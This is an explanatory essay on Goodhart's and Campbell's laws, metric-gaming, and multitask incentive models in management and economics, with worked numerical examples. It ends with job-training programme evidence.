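# Metric-gaming and cargo-cult adoption of management frameworks when performance is measured by proxies

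## What a performance proxy is and what Goodhart's and Campbell's laws say

Metric-gaming means raising a performance number without improving the result it stands for. It arises where organisations judge work by figures because they cannot see the results directly. Cargo-cult adoption, a related habit, means copying the visible parts of a management method, such as the meetings and job titles of the software framework Scrum, without the conditions that made the method work. Scholars of management, psychology, economics and anthropology have written about the measurement side of the problem since the 1950s, and their best-known conclusions are known as Goodhart's law and Campbell's law.

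For example, the sociologist Peter Blau described a public employment office where staff interviewed people who were out of work, contacted employers about vacancies and tried to match the two. Managers rated interviewers by the number of interviews they held. Interviewers hurried from one interview to the next, and few applicants found jobs. Austin (1996), in *Measuring and Managing Performance in Organizations*, explains that interviewing produces nothing of value if nobody contacts employers, however hard the staff work.

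### Outcomes, proxies and targets

An outcome is the result an organisation wants, in this case people in suitable work. A proxy is a number the organisation uses in place of an outcome it finds hard to observe, such as the interview count. A target is a value of a proxy that people are rewarded for reaching or penalised for missing. A manager can use the interview count just to gauge how the office is doing, but promoting whoever holds forty interviews a week makes forty a target.

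Organisations often have good reason to use proxies because the outcome they care about arrives too late to act on. Journal editors would like to know whether other laboratories will be able to repeat a study's result before they accept it, but Braganza (2022) notes in *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* that this information isn't available at the time. In education, the delay lasts decades. Manheim (2023), in *Building less-flawed metrics*, includes a student's later satisfaction with life, fitness for the job market and understanding of public affairs among the goals of education. None of these can be seen at the end of term, so people look at grades and college completion.

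Other outcomes are produced by many people together. If twenty programmers build a product that sells well, the sales figure doesn't show which of them made it good. Much skilled work is also hard to observe from outside. Austin describes the employment contract as necessarily vague: neither side knows in advance what the job will require, the employee has to use discretion, and the employee learns things on the job that the employer does not know. The employer therefore has trouble telling whether the employee has kept the agreement.

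A committee with five candidates for one promotion has to rank them, and Braganza argues that any such ranking ends up on a single scale, whatever went into it. He thinks organisations often have no alternative to proxies, and that this is why the dangers deserve attention. Manheim is more critical of the proxies organisations pick, because they so often pick them for convenience. For example, the physicist J. E. Hirsch recommended his citation index for scientists partly because anyone could easily compute it from an existing database.

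A proxy can fail to track its outcome even when nobody is gaming it. Thomas and Uminsky (2020), in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, describe a study by Mullainathan and Obermeyer, who searched medical records for the factors that best predicted a future stroke. Accidental injuries, benign breast lumps and colonoscopies were among the strongest predictors. A stroke appeared in the records only if the patient could get care, went to a doctor, had the right tests and received a billing code for stroke, so the model was mostly identifying people who use health care a lot. Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern were concerned with a different case, in which people are trying to hit a number.

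### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

Charles Goodhart is a British economist who worked for many years at the Bank of England. In the early 1970s, central banks wanted to control inflation by targeting something they could influence more directly. They chose monetary aggregates, which are totals such as cash plus bank deposits. Each country picked the aggregate that had until then kept the steadiest relationship with national income in money terms, and hence with inflation. Britain changed its approach to monetary management in 1971, and Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*, called the experience that followed "troublesome and at times unhappy".

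By 1975 many of the relationships had broken down. In a later encyclopaedia entry, *Goodhart's law* (2015), Goodhart allows that the oil shock and the other upheavals of 1973 and 1974 would have weakened these relationships anyway. But he was struck that the breakdown seemed worst for the aggregates the banks had chosen as targets. Gerald Bouey, governor of the Bank of Canada, reputedly said, "We did not leave the monetary targets; rather they left us."

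At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart stated the pattern as a law: "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once the authorities put pressure on it "for control purposes". He meant it as a "humorous, throwaway line" and says that it rested on limited observation. He contrasts it with the Lucas critique, the economist Robert Lucas's developed argument that people change their behaviour when policy changes, so relationships estimated under the old policy mislead under the new one. The evidence from the 1970s is thin. If a central bank picks the aggregate with the best past record, some of that record was probably luck, so the aggregate would perform a little worse afterwards even if nobody reacted to the target. Goodhart's entry adds to the Lucas critique that the authorities who set a target also want to show that they met it, and may overlook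 manipulation by the people they regulate so that they can claim success.

Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who studied how to evaluate social programmes, made a similar point slightly before Goodhart. He presented a version of *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976) at a conference in Visegrád, Hungary, in May 1974. Campbell's law is that the more people use a quantitative social indicator for decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more likely it will be to distort and corrupt the activity it should monitor.

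Campbell's police example shows both halves of his law. Some American police departments came under pressure over their clearance rates, the share of crimes that they solved. Officers could corrupt the rate by not recording a complaint, or by recording it only after they had solved the case, and hardly anyone could check because no independent record of complaints existed. More seriously, the pressure also corrupted the administration of justice. The sociologist Jerome Skolnick found that a burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to more of the unsolved burglaries on the books, and he believed that many such burglars were confessing to crimes they had not committed.

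Campbell's phrase "the more" means that the pressure to corrupt an indicator grows as decisions depend on it more. In Chicago, people trusted the census and suspected the vote, even though the vote had elaborate safeguards and the census had very few. Campbell thought they were right. Votes decided jobs, money and power, so people had reason to tamper with them, while the census had until recently decided very little. He fairly described his evidence as "predominantly anecdotal", but he took it seriously.

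The wording most people now quote as Goodhart's law came more than twenty years later, in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), an essay by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern on the audit of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Strathern was passing on a formulation by Keith Hoskin, who had attached Goodhart's name to it the year before. Her example was the upper second-class degree, or 2.1. The more everyone expects a 2.1, the less it distinguishes between students.

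Goodhart's law, Campbell's law and Strathern's wording make different claims. Goodhart's law concerns a relationship between two quantities. The money supply had helped to predict inflation, but it stopped doing so once central banks tried to guide policy by it, and this didn't require anyone to cheat. Manheim draws a similar contrast, in which Goodhart saw inference about a system fail when the rules changed, while Campbell saw participants exploit the metric. Campbell's law is also a matter of degree, and it is the only one of the three that includes damage to the work as well as to the measure. Strathern's wording omits Goodhart's "tend to" and Campbell's "the more", and it concerns only the quality of the measure.

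Strathern's sentence can therefore be true of a target that succeeded. If universities taught so well that every student earned a 2.1, employers could no longer use the grade to compare graduates. It would have ceased to be a good measure, even though the students had learned more. An argument that targets do harm needs the second half of Campbell's law, and evidence that it holds in the case at hand. Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern did not specify how much pressure it takes to degrade a measure or how fast the measure degrades, so "law" overstates the precision of their claims.

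Management scholars had made similar complaints. According to the accounting scholar James R. Martin's summary of a 1956 paper by V. F. Ridgway, Ridgway collected cases in which single, multiple and composite measures had all led staff to act against the interests of the whole organisation. Steven Kerr's 1975 article "On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B" discusses organisations that reward one kind of behaviour while hoping for another.

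### Measuring to motivate and measuring to inform

Austin examined whether managers could keep measuring performance but remove the pressure, if pressure is what does the damage. He distinguishes motivational measurement, which is meant to change what people do, usually by tying pay or promotion to a figure, from informational measurement, which is meant to inform managers without changing behaviour. Figures describe the work best when people act as though they were not being measured.

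Informational measurement can help redesign a process. Frederick Taylor, the engineer who founded scientific management, found by experiment that a labourer shifted more coal or ore in a day if he lifted less than his maximum load each time. Such measurement can also help coordinate daily work, as when a print shop tracks its stock of paper to avoid running out.

Managers can use the same measure for different purposes. For example, a manager who knows how far a software project has fallen behind its plan can use that figure to decide which project leader gets the largest raise, to find out what is wrong with the way the firm develops software, or to decide when to send more people. Employees know this, so unless trust is unusually high, they tend not to believe a promise that management will use a measure only for information, and they prepare for being judged by it. Even without that fear,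 as Ridgway had noted, people treat a measure as a sign of which parts of the job matter.

Robert Kaplan and David Norton, who popularised the balanced scorecard, a set of measures for senior managers, compared such measures to the dials in an aircraft cockpit. Austin thought the comparison should include gremlins who work the flaps and the fuel and also control the dial readings, because they fear the pilot might replace them. Such a plane could fly into a mountainside while every instrument reading looked normal.

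So a proxy can start to work as a target before anyone has announced one. Austin regards some dysfunction as close to inevitable unless the measure is perfect, leaving no room to subvert it, or the organisation's culture makes using figures to judge people unthinkable. His argument about incentives is strong, but he acknowledges that he went looking for failures, and a collection of failures cannot show how often measurement goes wrong.

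### Four responses to a target

Suppose the employment office sets its target of forty interviews a week. An interviewer might respond by reading each file beforehand, which shortens the interviews without making them worse. This is the real improvement the manager hoped for.

The interviewer might instead stop ringing employers and spend those hours on interviews. This is effort shifting, which means moving real work from unmeasured tasks to measured ones. Martin cites a factory case from Ridgway in which production managers neglected repairs and maintenance to pursue monthly output records. Economists have modelled this response formally.

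Or the interviewer might call the same applicant in three times when once would do. This is gaming, which means raising the proxy through actions that do little or nothing for the outcome, without falsifying records. Recording interviews that never took place is falsification, because the reported value is untrue.

Gaming differs from falsification in that the record remains true. In an American experiment at Texarkana, private contractors whose pay depended on pupils' test gains taught them the answers to particular questions on the final test. This was scandalous, but it was gaming because the pupils really gave those answers. Thomas and Uminsky mention teachers and principals in Georgia, Indiana and several other states who falsified records by altering pupils' scores. An auditor who checks the records can detect falsification but not gaming.

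The line between effort shifting and gaming is less clear. Campbell reported that when employment offices rated staff by the number of people they placed in jobs, staff concentrated on the easiest applicants and neglected those who most needed help. This was gaming if the easy applicants would have found work anyway, because the placements then achieved almost nothing. Otherwise, staff had shifted useful effort from one group to another.

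One target can produce all four responses at once, because people respond to it differently and the same person may respond differently under strain. In the 2000s, the English health service set targets for waiting times in emergency departments. According to Thomas and Uminsky's summary of a 2006 study by Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood, some hospitals cancelled scheduled operations to move extra staff into the emergency department. The extra staff presumably helped the patients there, but cancelling the operations was effort shifting. Some hospitals made patients wait in queues of ambulances. Some put stretchers in hallways and called them beds, which is gaming at best and close to a false record.

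Official figures showed that 90 per cent of patients were seen within four hours, but only 69 per cent of patients surveyed said they had been. False entries could explain the gap, as could time spent waiting in ambulances, if patients counted it and the hospital started counting only when they came through the door. Better care, cancelled operations, parked ambulances and any invented times would all have contributed to the 90 per cent figure, and the patient survey was needed to show that something was wrong with it.

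## How pay for measured work draws effort from unmeasured work

The English hospitals that cancelled operations to staff their emergency departments were shifting effort from one task to another. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) modelled this response in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. Earlier economic models usually gave the worker a single task. In those models, a bonus makes people work harder but also exposes them to bad luck, and they want compensation for the risk. On that theory, bonuses should be much more common than they are. Holmstrom and Milgrom wanted to explain why many employers pay a fixed wage even where they have good measures of output.

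Their main example is a dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drop creative thinking, curiosity, and practice in speaking and writing, and to teach the narrow skills on the test. The opponents concluded that a fixed wage would be better than a bonus based only on the measurable part of the job.

### What the worker chooses and what the employer sees

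In the model, a worker decides how much effort to put into each of several tasks. Effort is a burden to the worker, and each extra unit is more burdensome than the last. The efforts together benefit the employer, who can't see them and may not see the benefit either. The employer sees only signals, such as test scores, which reflect both effort and luck. Pay is a fixed sum plus a bonus rate multiplied by the signal. The worker knows this rule and chooses the efforts that best balance pay against the burden, and the employer sets the rate with that response in mind.

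The tasks compete because they draw on the same person's effort. A teacher who has spent the evening preparing test drills finds it harder to spend another hour marking essays. Economists call tasks substitutes when more effort on one makes further effort on the other harder. Tasks can also be complements. If preparing drills made it easier to teach reasoning, for instance, a bonus for drills would help both.

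With substitutes, an employer has two ways to get more of a task, which are to reward it or to cut the reward for whatever competes with it. If nobody can measure the task, only the second is available. Holmstrom and Milgrom derive the best bonus rate for the measured task when the other has no measure:

b = (B1 − B2 × C12/C22) / (1 + rσ² × (C11 − C12²/C22))

B1 and B2 are the employer's gain from one more unit of effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks, respectively. C11 and C22 are how fast the cost of each task climbs as the worker does more of it, and C12 is how much work on one task raises the cost of the other. r is the worker's dislike of risk, and σ² is the amount of luck in the measure.

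The bottom of the fraction reflects the older theory, in which luck and fear of risk lower the bonus. The top subtracts the benefit the employer loses on the unmeasured task. If that loss is larger than B1, the best rate is negative, so the employer would want to discourage measured work that is useful in itself. This can happen even when luck doesn't affect the measure.

### A programmer with two tasks

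Suppose a programmer divides effort between new features, which the employer counts, and quality, which nobody measures. Call the two efforts e1 and e2. The programmer gets 6 units of satisfaction from each unit of effort on either task, plus a bonus of b for each unit on features, and so maximises:

(6 + b)e1 + 6e2 − ½(e1² + e2² + e1e2)

The final term, e1e2, makes the tasks compete. Another unit of quality work costs the programmer e2 + ½e1, which goes up as feature work goes up. The programmer adds effort to each task until one more unit would cost as much as it brings in:

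e1 + ½e2 = 6 + b

e2 + ½e1 = 6

Solving the two equations gives e1 = 4 + 4b/3 and e2 = 4 − 2b/3. Each unit of bonus adds 4/3 units of feature work and removes 2/3 of a unit of quality work. Suppose the product's value is e1 × e2, so features without quality are worth nothing.

| Bonus rate | Feature effort (measured) | Quality effort (unmeasured) | Total effort | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
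| 1.5 | 6 | 3 | 9 | 18 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 10 | 16 |
| 6 | 12 | 0 | 12 | 0 |

A small bonus helps, because the extra features are worth more than the lost quality. The product's value peaks at a bonus rate of 1.5 and then falls, while the feature count keeps rising. At a rate of 3, the count has doubled, the programmer is working a quarter harder, and the product is worth the same as under a plain salary. At 6, the count has tripled and the product is worthless. The programmer hasn't falsified anything, and a manager who sees only the feature count can't tell whether the rate is above or below 1.5.

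The rate of 1.5 gives the highest value, but that value doesn't account for the strain on the programmer, which the firm will have to make up for in salary. The formula for the best bonus includes that strain. With these numbers, and if luck doesn't affect the measure, the formula reduces to b = e2 − ½e1, which holds at a rate of about 0.86.

The harm in this example comes entirely from competition between the tasks. Without the e1e2 term in the programmer's costs, quality effort would stay at 6 whatever the bonus, and value would rise with every increase in the rate.

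### When a fixed wage is best

Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove the stronger result that the best bonus can be zero. In their example, a contractor is renovating a house, and the owner can measure whether the work finishes on time but not courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice. The contractor will willingly do a certain amount of work and doesn't mind how it is split between finishing on time and the things the owner can't measure. If those things get no attention, the job is worth nothing to the owner.

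A contractor paid a fixed price does as much work as they are willing to do and divides it as the owner asks. If the owner adds even a small bonus for punctuality, the contractor earns more for time spent on the timetable but not for time spent on the details, and so puts all their effort into the timetable. A penalty for punctuality would be no better, because the contractor would neglect the timetable and do less work overall. The fixed price is therefore best, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk and punctuality is measured exactly.

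This result is more extreme than the programmer's because the contractor's hours are perfectly interchangeable and the contractor takes no particular pride in either part of the job. The programmer's tasks interfere with each other only partly, so the programmer still does most of the quality work under a modest bonus. The best bonus may therefore be zero or merely small, depending on the job.

Holmstrom and Milgrom cite several patterns in real contracts that fit their theory. Commercial building contracts often reward timely completion, but home renovation contracts seldom do, which they think is because commercial buyers are better able to specify and check quality. Among makers of electronic components, the best predictor that a firm would employ its own sales staff instead of independent agents was how hard it was to measure each salesperson's sales. In American fast food, franchise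 holders paid the chain at most 10 per cent of sales as royalties, while managers of near-identical company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentive pay. On this theory, a company manager with a strong sales bonus would neglect the long-term condition of the business, which a franchise holder has reason to protect.

These patterns in the contracts firms chose don't show anyone's effort moving from one task to another, and they could have other explanations. For example, Holmstrom and Milgrom acknowledge that homeowners often change the design partway through, which would make a deadline clause useless.

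The theory also predicts that strong incentives work where a job has few unmeasured parts. *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)* (Gibbons, 2001), a survey of this research, describes Edward Lazear's study of a company that replaced car windscreens. When the company switched from salaries to pay per windscreen, output rose, partly because the installers worked harder and partly because the new pay attracted and kept people who did well under it. Gibbons regards the case as an exception because few jobs are as narrow and easy to monitor.

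### Alignment between the measure and the value

A bonus can go wrong by making tasks compete for effort, or by rewarding actions that have no value. Baker (1992), in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*, studied contracts that pay for something other than the employer's real objective. Such contracts generally fall short of the ideal even when the worker is risk-neutral, and the size of the shortfall depends on how the measure relates to the objective.

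Gibbons gives a simple version with two actions, a1 and a2. The worker's contribution is f1a1 + f2a2, and the measure is g1a1 + g2a2, each with some luck added. The cost to the worker is ½a1² + ½a2², so here the actions don't compete. A worker who earns a bonus of b per unit of the measure will choose a1 = g1b and a2 = g2b. In other words, the worker does more of whatever moves the measure, whether or not it moves the value. The best bonus rate is:

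b* = (f1g1 + f2g2) / (g1² + g2²) = (|f| / |g|) × cos θ

f and g can be pictured as arrows, with f showing how the actions affect value and g showing how they affect the measure. Their lengths are |f| and |g|, and θ is the angle between them. Cos θ is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, in which case the best bonus is zero. The ratio of lengths only adjusts for scale, because a measure that responds strongly to effort needs a lower bonus rate.

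For example, a helpdesk worker might earn a bonus for each ticket closed. Solving a customer's problem adds 3 to value and 1 to the count. Splitting one ticket into several adds nothing to value and 2 to the count. The best bonus rate is then 0.6, whereas it would be 3 if the worker couldn't split tickets. At any positive rate, the worker puts twice as much effort into splitting tickets as into solving problems, so changing the rate changes only the total effort. Even at the best rate, the scheme yields only a fifth (cos² θ) of the net gain from a perfectly aligned measure.

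The helpdesk worker who split tickets was gaming the measure, while the programmer who neglected quality to build more features was shifting effort. The two problems can occur together. Raising the bonus rate makes the programmer's mix of work worse, but the helpdesk worker's mix is bad even at a low rate.

A high correlation with value does not make a performance measure good, though people often think it does, and Gibbons credits Baker's later work with clearing this up. A division's accounting earnings and its parent company's share price might move together for years because booms and recessions affect both. But earnings reflect only short-run actions, while the share price also reflects long-run ones. A manager whose bonus depended on earnings would therefore have reason to neglect the long run, and the company could have learned very little about this from the correlation.

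### What Austin added

Austin applied this theory to software management. His model has a customer, an employer and a worker. The customer decides what the work is worth and prefers a certain mix of effort for any given amount of work. The worker wants money and dislikes effort, as in earlier models, but Austin adds internal motivation, a wish to do the job well for its own sake. Left alone, such a worker does less than the employer would like but divides the effort as the customer would want.

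An employer can leave a worker unsupervised, measure and reward every aspect of the work that matters to the customer (which Austin calls full supervision), or measure and reward only some of those aspects (partial supervision). Under partial supervision, the worker shifts effort away from the mix the customer prefers. An employer can also spend money on strengthening internal motivation and then delegate. In his chapter comparing delegation with measurement, Austin recommends working out the profit from each, which depends on the task, the organisation and how motivated the staff already are.

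Full supervision is expensive when many things matter, and impossible when some of them can't be measured. Austin concludes that software development is usually a poor fit for control by measurement. Managers who try it will mostly end up with partial supervision, which he thinks they easily mistake for full supervision. Tom DeMarco and Timothy Lister, two software consultants, go further in their foreword to Austin's book. They call dysfunction "the rule" and say that anyone who measures knowledge workers risks causing it.

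The strength of this claim depends on the definition of dysfunction. DeMarco and Lister describe dysfunction as the measured number going up while the real goal suffers. Code Arcana's *A review of Measuring and Managing Performance in Organizations* uses a looser definition, calling a scheme dysfunctional whenever the worker departs from the customer's preferred mix. By that definition, the bonus rate of 1.5 is dysfunctional, because the programmer puts twice as much effort into features as into quality when the best split is equal. But the product is worth 18 instead of 16, so the bonus worked by DeMarco and Lister's description.

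Partial measurement plausibly nearly always distorts the mix of work in software. The claim that it nearly always leaves the customer worse off is much stronger, and depends on the size of the bonus and how strongly the tasks compete for effort.

Code Arcana also points out that delegation may look better than it is because the case for it assumes workers know what customers want. Many companies leave that knowledge with product managers, and a well-motivated programmer who lacks it may also put unsupervised effort in the wrong place.

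### Testing the assumptions

Holmstrom and Milgrom's employer must know what each task costs the worker to work out the best bonus. Austin's chapter on designing incentive systems similarly assumes an employer who knows the customer's preferences and can compare the cost and revenue of every mix of effort. Real managers know far less. A second programmer might be like the first but get only 4.5 units of satisfaction from quality work instead of 6. Without a bonus, this programmer puts 5 into features and 2 into quality, for a value of 10. At a bonus rate of 1.5, the programmer puts 7 into features and 1 into quality, and the value falls to 7.

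Any bonus would harm the second programmer's work, including the one that was best for the first. The manager would see feature effort rise by the same 2 units in both cases. Bond and Gomes (2009), in *Multitask principal-agent problems*, found a related weakness in their own models, where the best incentive schemes were generally "fragile" when conditions changed slightly.

Professional norms also matter. If the first programmer refuses on principle to let quality effort fall below 4, a bonus of 1.5 raises feature effort to 5.5 and value to 22. Under this norm, a higher bonus keeps adding value, but it also makes the programmer more tired. The renovation contractor had no such standards, so even the smallest bonus was enough to ruin the job.

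But the bonus may undermine a norm. Code Arcana reports that Austin thinks outside rewards usually damage internal motivation. If a bonus of 1.5 lowered the first programmer's satisfaction from quality work to 4.5, value would drop from 16 to 7 instead of rising to 18 as the employer had expected. *Performance-based incentives in knowledge work* (Austin and Larkey, 2000) later rebuilt the economists' models with assumptions taken from knowledge work and came to different conclusions about how to manage it.

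The models also leave out long employment relationships. Holmstrom and Milgrom have the worker choose effort once, and they think their model best suits pay over a month, a quarter or perhaps a year. Colleagues often discover bad code later than that, when they try to change it. An employer who expects to keep a programmer for years can wait and judge the work as a whole.

Some firms combine such judgement with measured output. According to Gibbons, about half of a worker's pay at Lincoln Electric, an American manufacturer known for paying by the piece, was a bonus based on a supervisor's view of qualities such as cooperation and dependability. Because no court can enforce a promise to judge someone fairly, the arrangement lasts only while each side has more to lose from a damaged reputation than it could gain by breaking its word. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1993) show in *Subjective Performance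 Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts* that better objective measures can sometimes help by making the relationship more valuable, so the firm has less reason to break its promises and can put more weight on judgement.

Finally, these models assume that pay rises by the same amount for every unit of the measure, whereas many real schemes pay a lump sum for reaching a quota. Gibbons points out that a worker who has passed the quota has no further reason to try until the next period starts. A lump-sum bonus can therefore distort the work even if the measure is good.

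### How much evidence Austin had

Austin's conclusions about software can be criticized for having little data behind them. His preface says he drew his answers "primarily from the model", though he also read widely in other people's research and asked eight experts on software measurement 26 open-ended questions. The experts had between fifteen and thirty years in the field, and he estimated that no more than twenty other people had the same standing, so he interviewed a fair share of the leading specialists.

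Still, the interviews recorded specialists' opinions, and Austin found what he called "the seeds of failure" in some of their advice. The interviews are reasonable evidence of how people in the field thought about measurement in the 1990s, but not of what happened to software teams whose pay depended on a measure.

Austin acknowledges in his chapter on building the model that a model is a simplification and that its conclusions follow from its assumptions. His argument establishes that a sensible employer and a conscientious worker can end up with worse software because of a bonus. Knowing how often this happens would require measuring how much quality real teams give up for each extra unit of counted output, which can't be determined from eight interviews.

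## Why a measure and its goal come apart under pressure

The bonus models describe what workers do once a number affects their pay, but a number can become a worse guide even if no worker reacts to it, because a manager uses it to choose. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways in which pressure on a proxy can break its statistical link with the goal. In the regressional variant, choosing a high score also means choosing a large error. In the extremal variant, the old relationship fails at extreme scores. In the causal variant, the manager's intervention breaks the link, and in the adversarial variant, other people break it while pursuing their own aims. Several of these often happen at once.

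### Choosing the best of 100 teams

Suppose a manager scores 100 teams and wants to pick the best one. Each score is the team's true performance plus an error, which might come from easy customers or a lucky quarter. Performance and error are independent, and each follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The teams don't know about the score, so they can't game it.

The scores have a variance of 1 + 1 = 2, so their standard deviation is about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning score is about 3.5. Performance and error contribute equally to the spread of scores, so on average each makes up half of any score. The winning team's expected true performance is therefore about 1.8, with error making up the rest of its score.

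The manager has still chosen well, because an average team performs at 0 and even the truly best team would average only about 2.5. But if next year's errors are unrelated to this year's, the winner's next score will average 1.8, and to a manager who expected 3.5, the team will seem to have grown complacent.

This is the regressional variant, which Manheim and Garrabrant say affects every inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of rational agents, treats it as the easiest variant to correct, because Bayes' rule shows how far to discount each score for its probable error. Here the manager should halve every score, which corrects the expectation but does not change the ranking. Discounting changes the choice only if some scores are noisier than others. A new team with a score of 4 and an error variance of 3 has an expected performance of 4 × 1/(1 + 3) = 1. An established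 team with a score of 3 and an error variance of 1 has an expected performance of 1.5, so it is the better choice despite its lower score.

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a forum post, objects that Goodhart's original law doesn't seem to have been about this effect, and that any definition that includes it must be very broad. The objection is fair, because the manager's choice hasn't changed how anyone works. Across all the teams, the correlation between score and performance is still 0.71, but it is weaker among the winners. In a very large firm with the same distributions, it would be 0.38 within the top tenth of teams and 0.30 within the top hundredth. A manager who studied only the winners might therefore wrongly suspect gaming.

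### When a few errors are enormous

Normal distributions make huge errors extremely rare. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) kept the same set-up, where the score is the goal plus an independent error, and worked out what happens with other distributions as selection gets stricter. They call Goodhart's law weak when raising the score further no longer helps the goal, and strong when it harms the goal.

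In a hypothetical firm, true performance is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Each team's score equals its true performance, except that one team in a hundred, good or bad, has had a windfall that adds 10 to 1,000 to its score. If the firm promotes the top tenth of teams by score, it gets mostly excellent ones, with an average performance of about 0.91. If it promotes only the top hundredth, it gets only the teams with windfalls, whose average performance is 0.5, the same as if it had chosen teams at random.

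El-Mhamdi and Hoang's main example of a heavy tail is the power law, under which enormous values are rare but far more common than under a bell curve. When a power-law error exceeds some level, the expected excess is proportional to that level. A weak team needs a larger error than a strong team to pass a high cutoff, so among the teams that pass, the weaker ones tend to exceed the cutoff by more and therefore have higher scores.

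The outcome depends on the tails of both the goal and the error:

| True performance | Independent error | Effect of ever stricter selection |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | Performance keeps rising, while its correlation with the score falls very slowly towards zero |
| Between 0 and 1 | Exponential | Performance rises, then levels off |
| Between 0 and 1 | Power law | Performance rises, then falls back to the average of all candidates |
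| Power law | Power law, thinner tail than performance | The score remains an excellent guide |
| Power law | Power law, much thicker tail than performance | Score and performance become negatively correlated among the winners |

When errors are thick-tailed, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that it can be counterproductive to select a smaller share of candidates than √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the correlation between score and goal across all candidates. By this rule, if the correlation is 0.9, the manager should select at least roughly the top half. At 0.99, the limit is the top 14 per cent. With normal errors and the same correlation of 0.99, the score would remain useful until the manager was picking about one candidate in fifty billion.

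The rule is rough. In one of their cases, where performance also had a power-law tail, following the rule would have meant stopping at one in 256, but harm began only when selection reached about one in four million, a level few firms have enough teams to reach.

When errors are independent of performance, a better team is always at least as likely as a worse one to reach any given score. Strict selection can therefore lose the gains from milder selection, but it can't do worse than choosing at random. It can do worse only if the errors depend on performance. El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed a case in which errors averaged zero and had the same variance at every level of performance, but the worst candidates' errors had the thickest tails. Stricter selection then drove expected performance down without limit, and a manager who checked only the average and spread of the errors would not have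 detected the problem.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, further studied dependence between the goal and the measure's error. When both were normally distributed and the goal varied more than the error, the goal kept rising under selection even if the two were correlated, a case they call benign. But in an example with heavy-tailed errors, where weak candidates tended to have the largest errors, selection drove the goal to its minimum. A firm could face this problem if its weakest teams had the most reason to inflate their scores.

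El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated 100,000 versions of an algorithm that recommends content to a user. The measure underestimated how far the user's stated preferences would drift towards whatever the algorithm had already shown. The measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the goal, but the version that scored highest on the measure scored 986 on the goal. The best version for the goal scored 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't regard this toy example as compelling evidence about what happens in practice. Majka and El-Mhamdi call for studies of how common heavy tails are in real applications. Without such studies, nobody can say how many organisations face the harmful cases.

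### Extreme scores, interventions and opponents

Suppose a firm's teams have always worked between 35 and 45 hours a week, and those with longer hours have finished more. If a manager then picks a team that works 80 hours, the pattern may not hold, because nobody has observed it at 80 hours and exhausted people may well finish less. This is the extremal variant, which Manheim and Garrabrant trace either to an overly simple model, such as a straight line drawn through part of a curve, or to a boundary beyond which things work differently. For example, a wind gauge may read too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was built for, so readings near its limit go with more damage than the earlier pattern would suggest.

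More data from teams working 35 to 45 hours would reduce ordinary error but reveal little about what happens at 80 hours. *Embedded Agency* compares regressional failure to interpolation and extremal failure to extrapolation, and describes the extremal kind as harder to anticipate because behaviour can change sharply with little warning.

The causal variant occurs only when the manager changes something. For example, teams with thorough documentation may also write more reliable software because experienced programmers do both. If the manager orders every team to write more documentation, the page count goes up but the software does not become more reliable. The manager could also interfere between the goal and the measure. Reliable software lowers the complaint count by giving users less to complain about, but hiding the complaint form also lowers the count.

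The manager could instead give every team experienced programmers. Documentation and reliability would both improve, but the amount of documentation would become a poorer guide to which team was more reliable, since the teams would no longer differ in experience. Manheim and Garrabrant similarly describe a teacher who trains pupils in general test-taking skills, which is likely to make their scores on two different tests less closely correlated. As with the 2.1 degree, the correlation can weaken without the outcome getting worse.

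In the adversarial variant, someone other than the manager acts on the measure, often because the manager has given them a reason to. British authorities in colonial India supposedly paid a reward for dead cobras, which led people to breed cobras to kill and left the country with more of them. A manager who pays programmers for each bug they fix may likewise get code with more bugs.

People may also exploit a measure that carries no reward if they know how the manager will use it. Suppose a director always funds the project with the most users, and a team leader wants to work in a new programming language. The leader can offer free trials of every project written in that language, attracting users who will never pay. The director then funds the project with the most users, unintentionally choosing the leader's preferred language.

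The "adversarial" category can include effort shifting, gaming and falsification, and *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* finds it too broad to be much use. Manheim and Garrabrant do subdivide it, and they note that people can act through any of the other variants. For instance, a team that knows its manager rewards long hours may work past the point where long hours help.

### A test on job-training centres

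These responses are difficult to observe in a real organisation. Under the Job Training Partnership Act, a US federal programme, local training centres could earn extra funding by meeting standards on measures such as the share of trainees in work. Critics suspected centres of favouring the applicants who were easiest to place, as the employment offices Campbell described had done. To prove harm, a researcher would have to show that other applicants would have gained more from the training, but nobody can observe what a trainee would have earned without it.

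Courty and Marschke, in *A General Test of Gaming*, proposed a way to test for gaming without observing it directly. A researcher estimates the correlation between a measure and the organisation's true goal before and after the organisation attaches a reward to the measure. If people game the measure, the correlation should fall.

Suppose the share of a training centre's trainees in work reflects the centre's true effect plus independent luck, each with a variance of 1. The correlation between that share and the true effect is 1/√2, or about 0.71. A reward then leads centres to game the measure, some much more than others. If the gaming adds independent variation with a variance of 2, the correlation drops to 1/√4, or 0.5.

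The programme's early measures recorded whether trainees had a job on the day they left. In the early 1990s, the US Department of Labor moved to measures taken three months later, partly because it thought centres were relying on quick job placements instead of intensive training. This natural experiment let Courty and Marschke compare how closely the three-month measures tracked the goal before and after they began to count towards awards.

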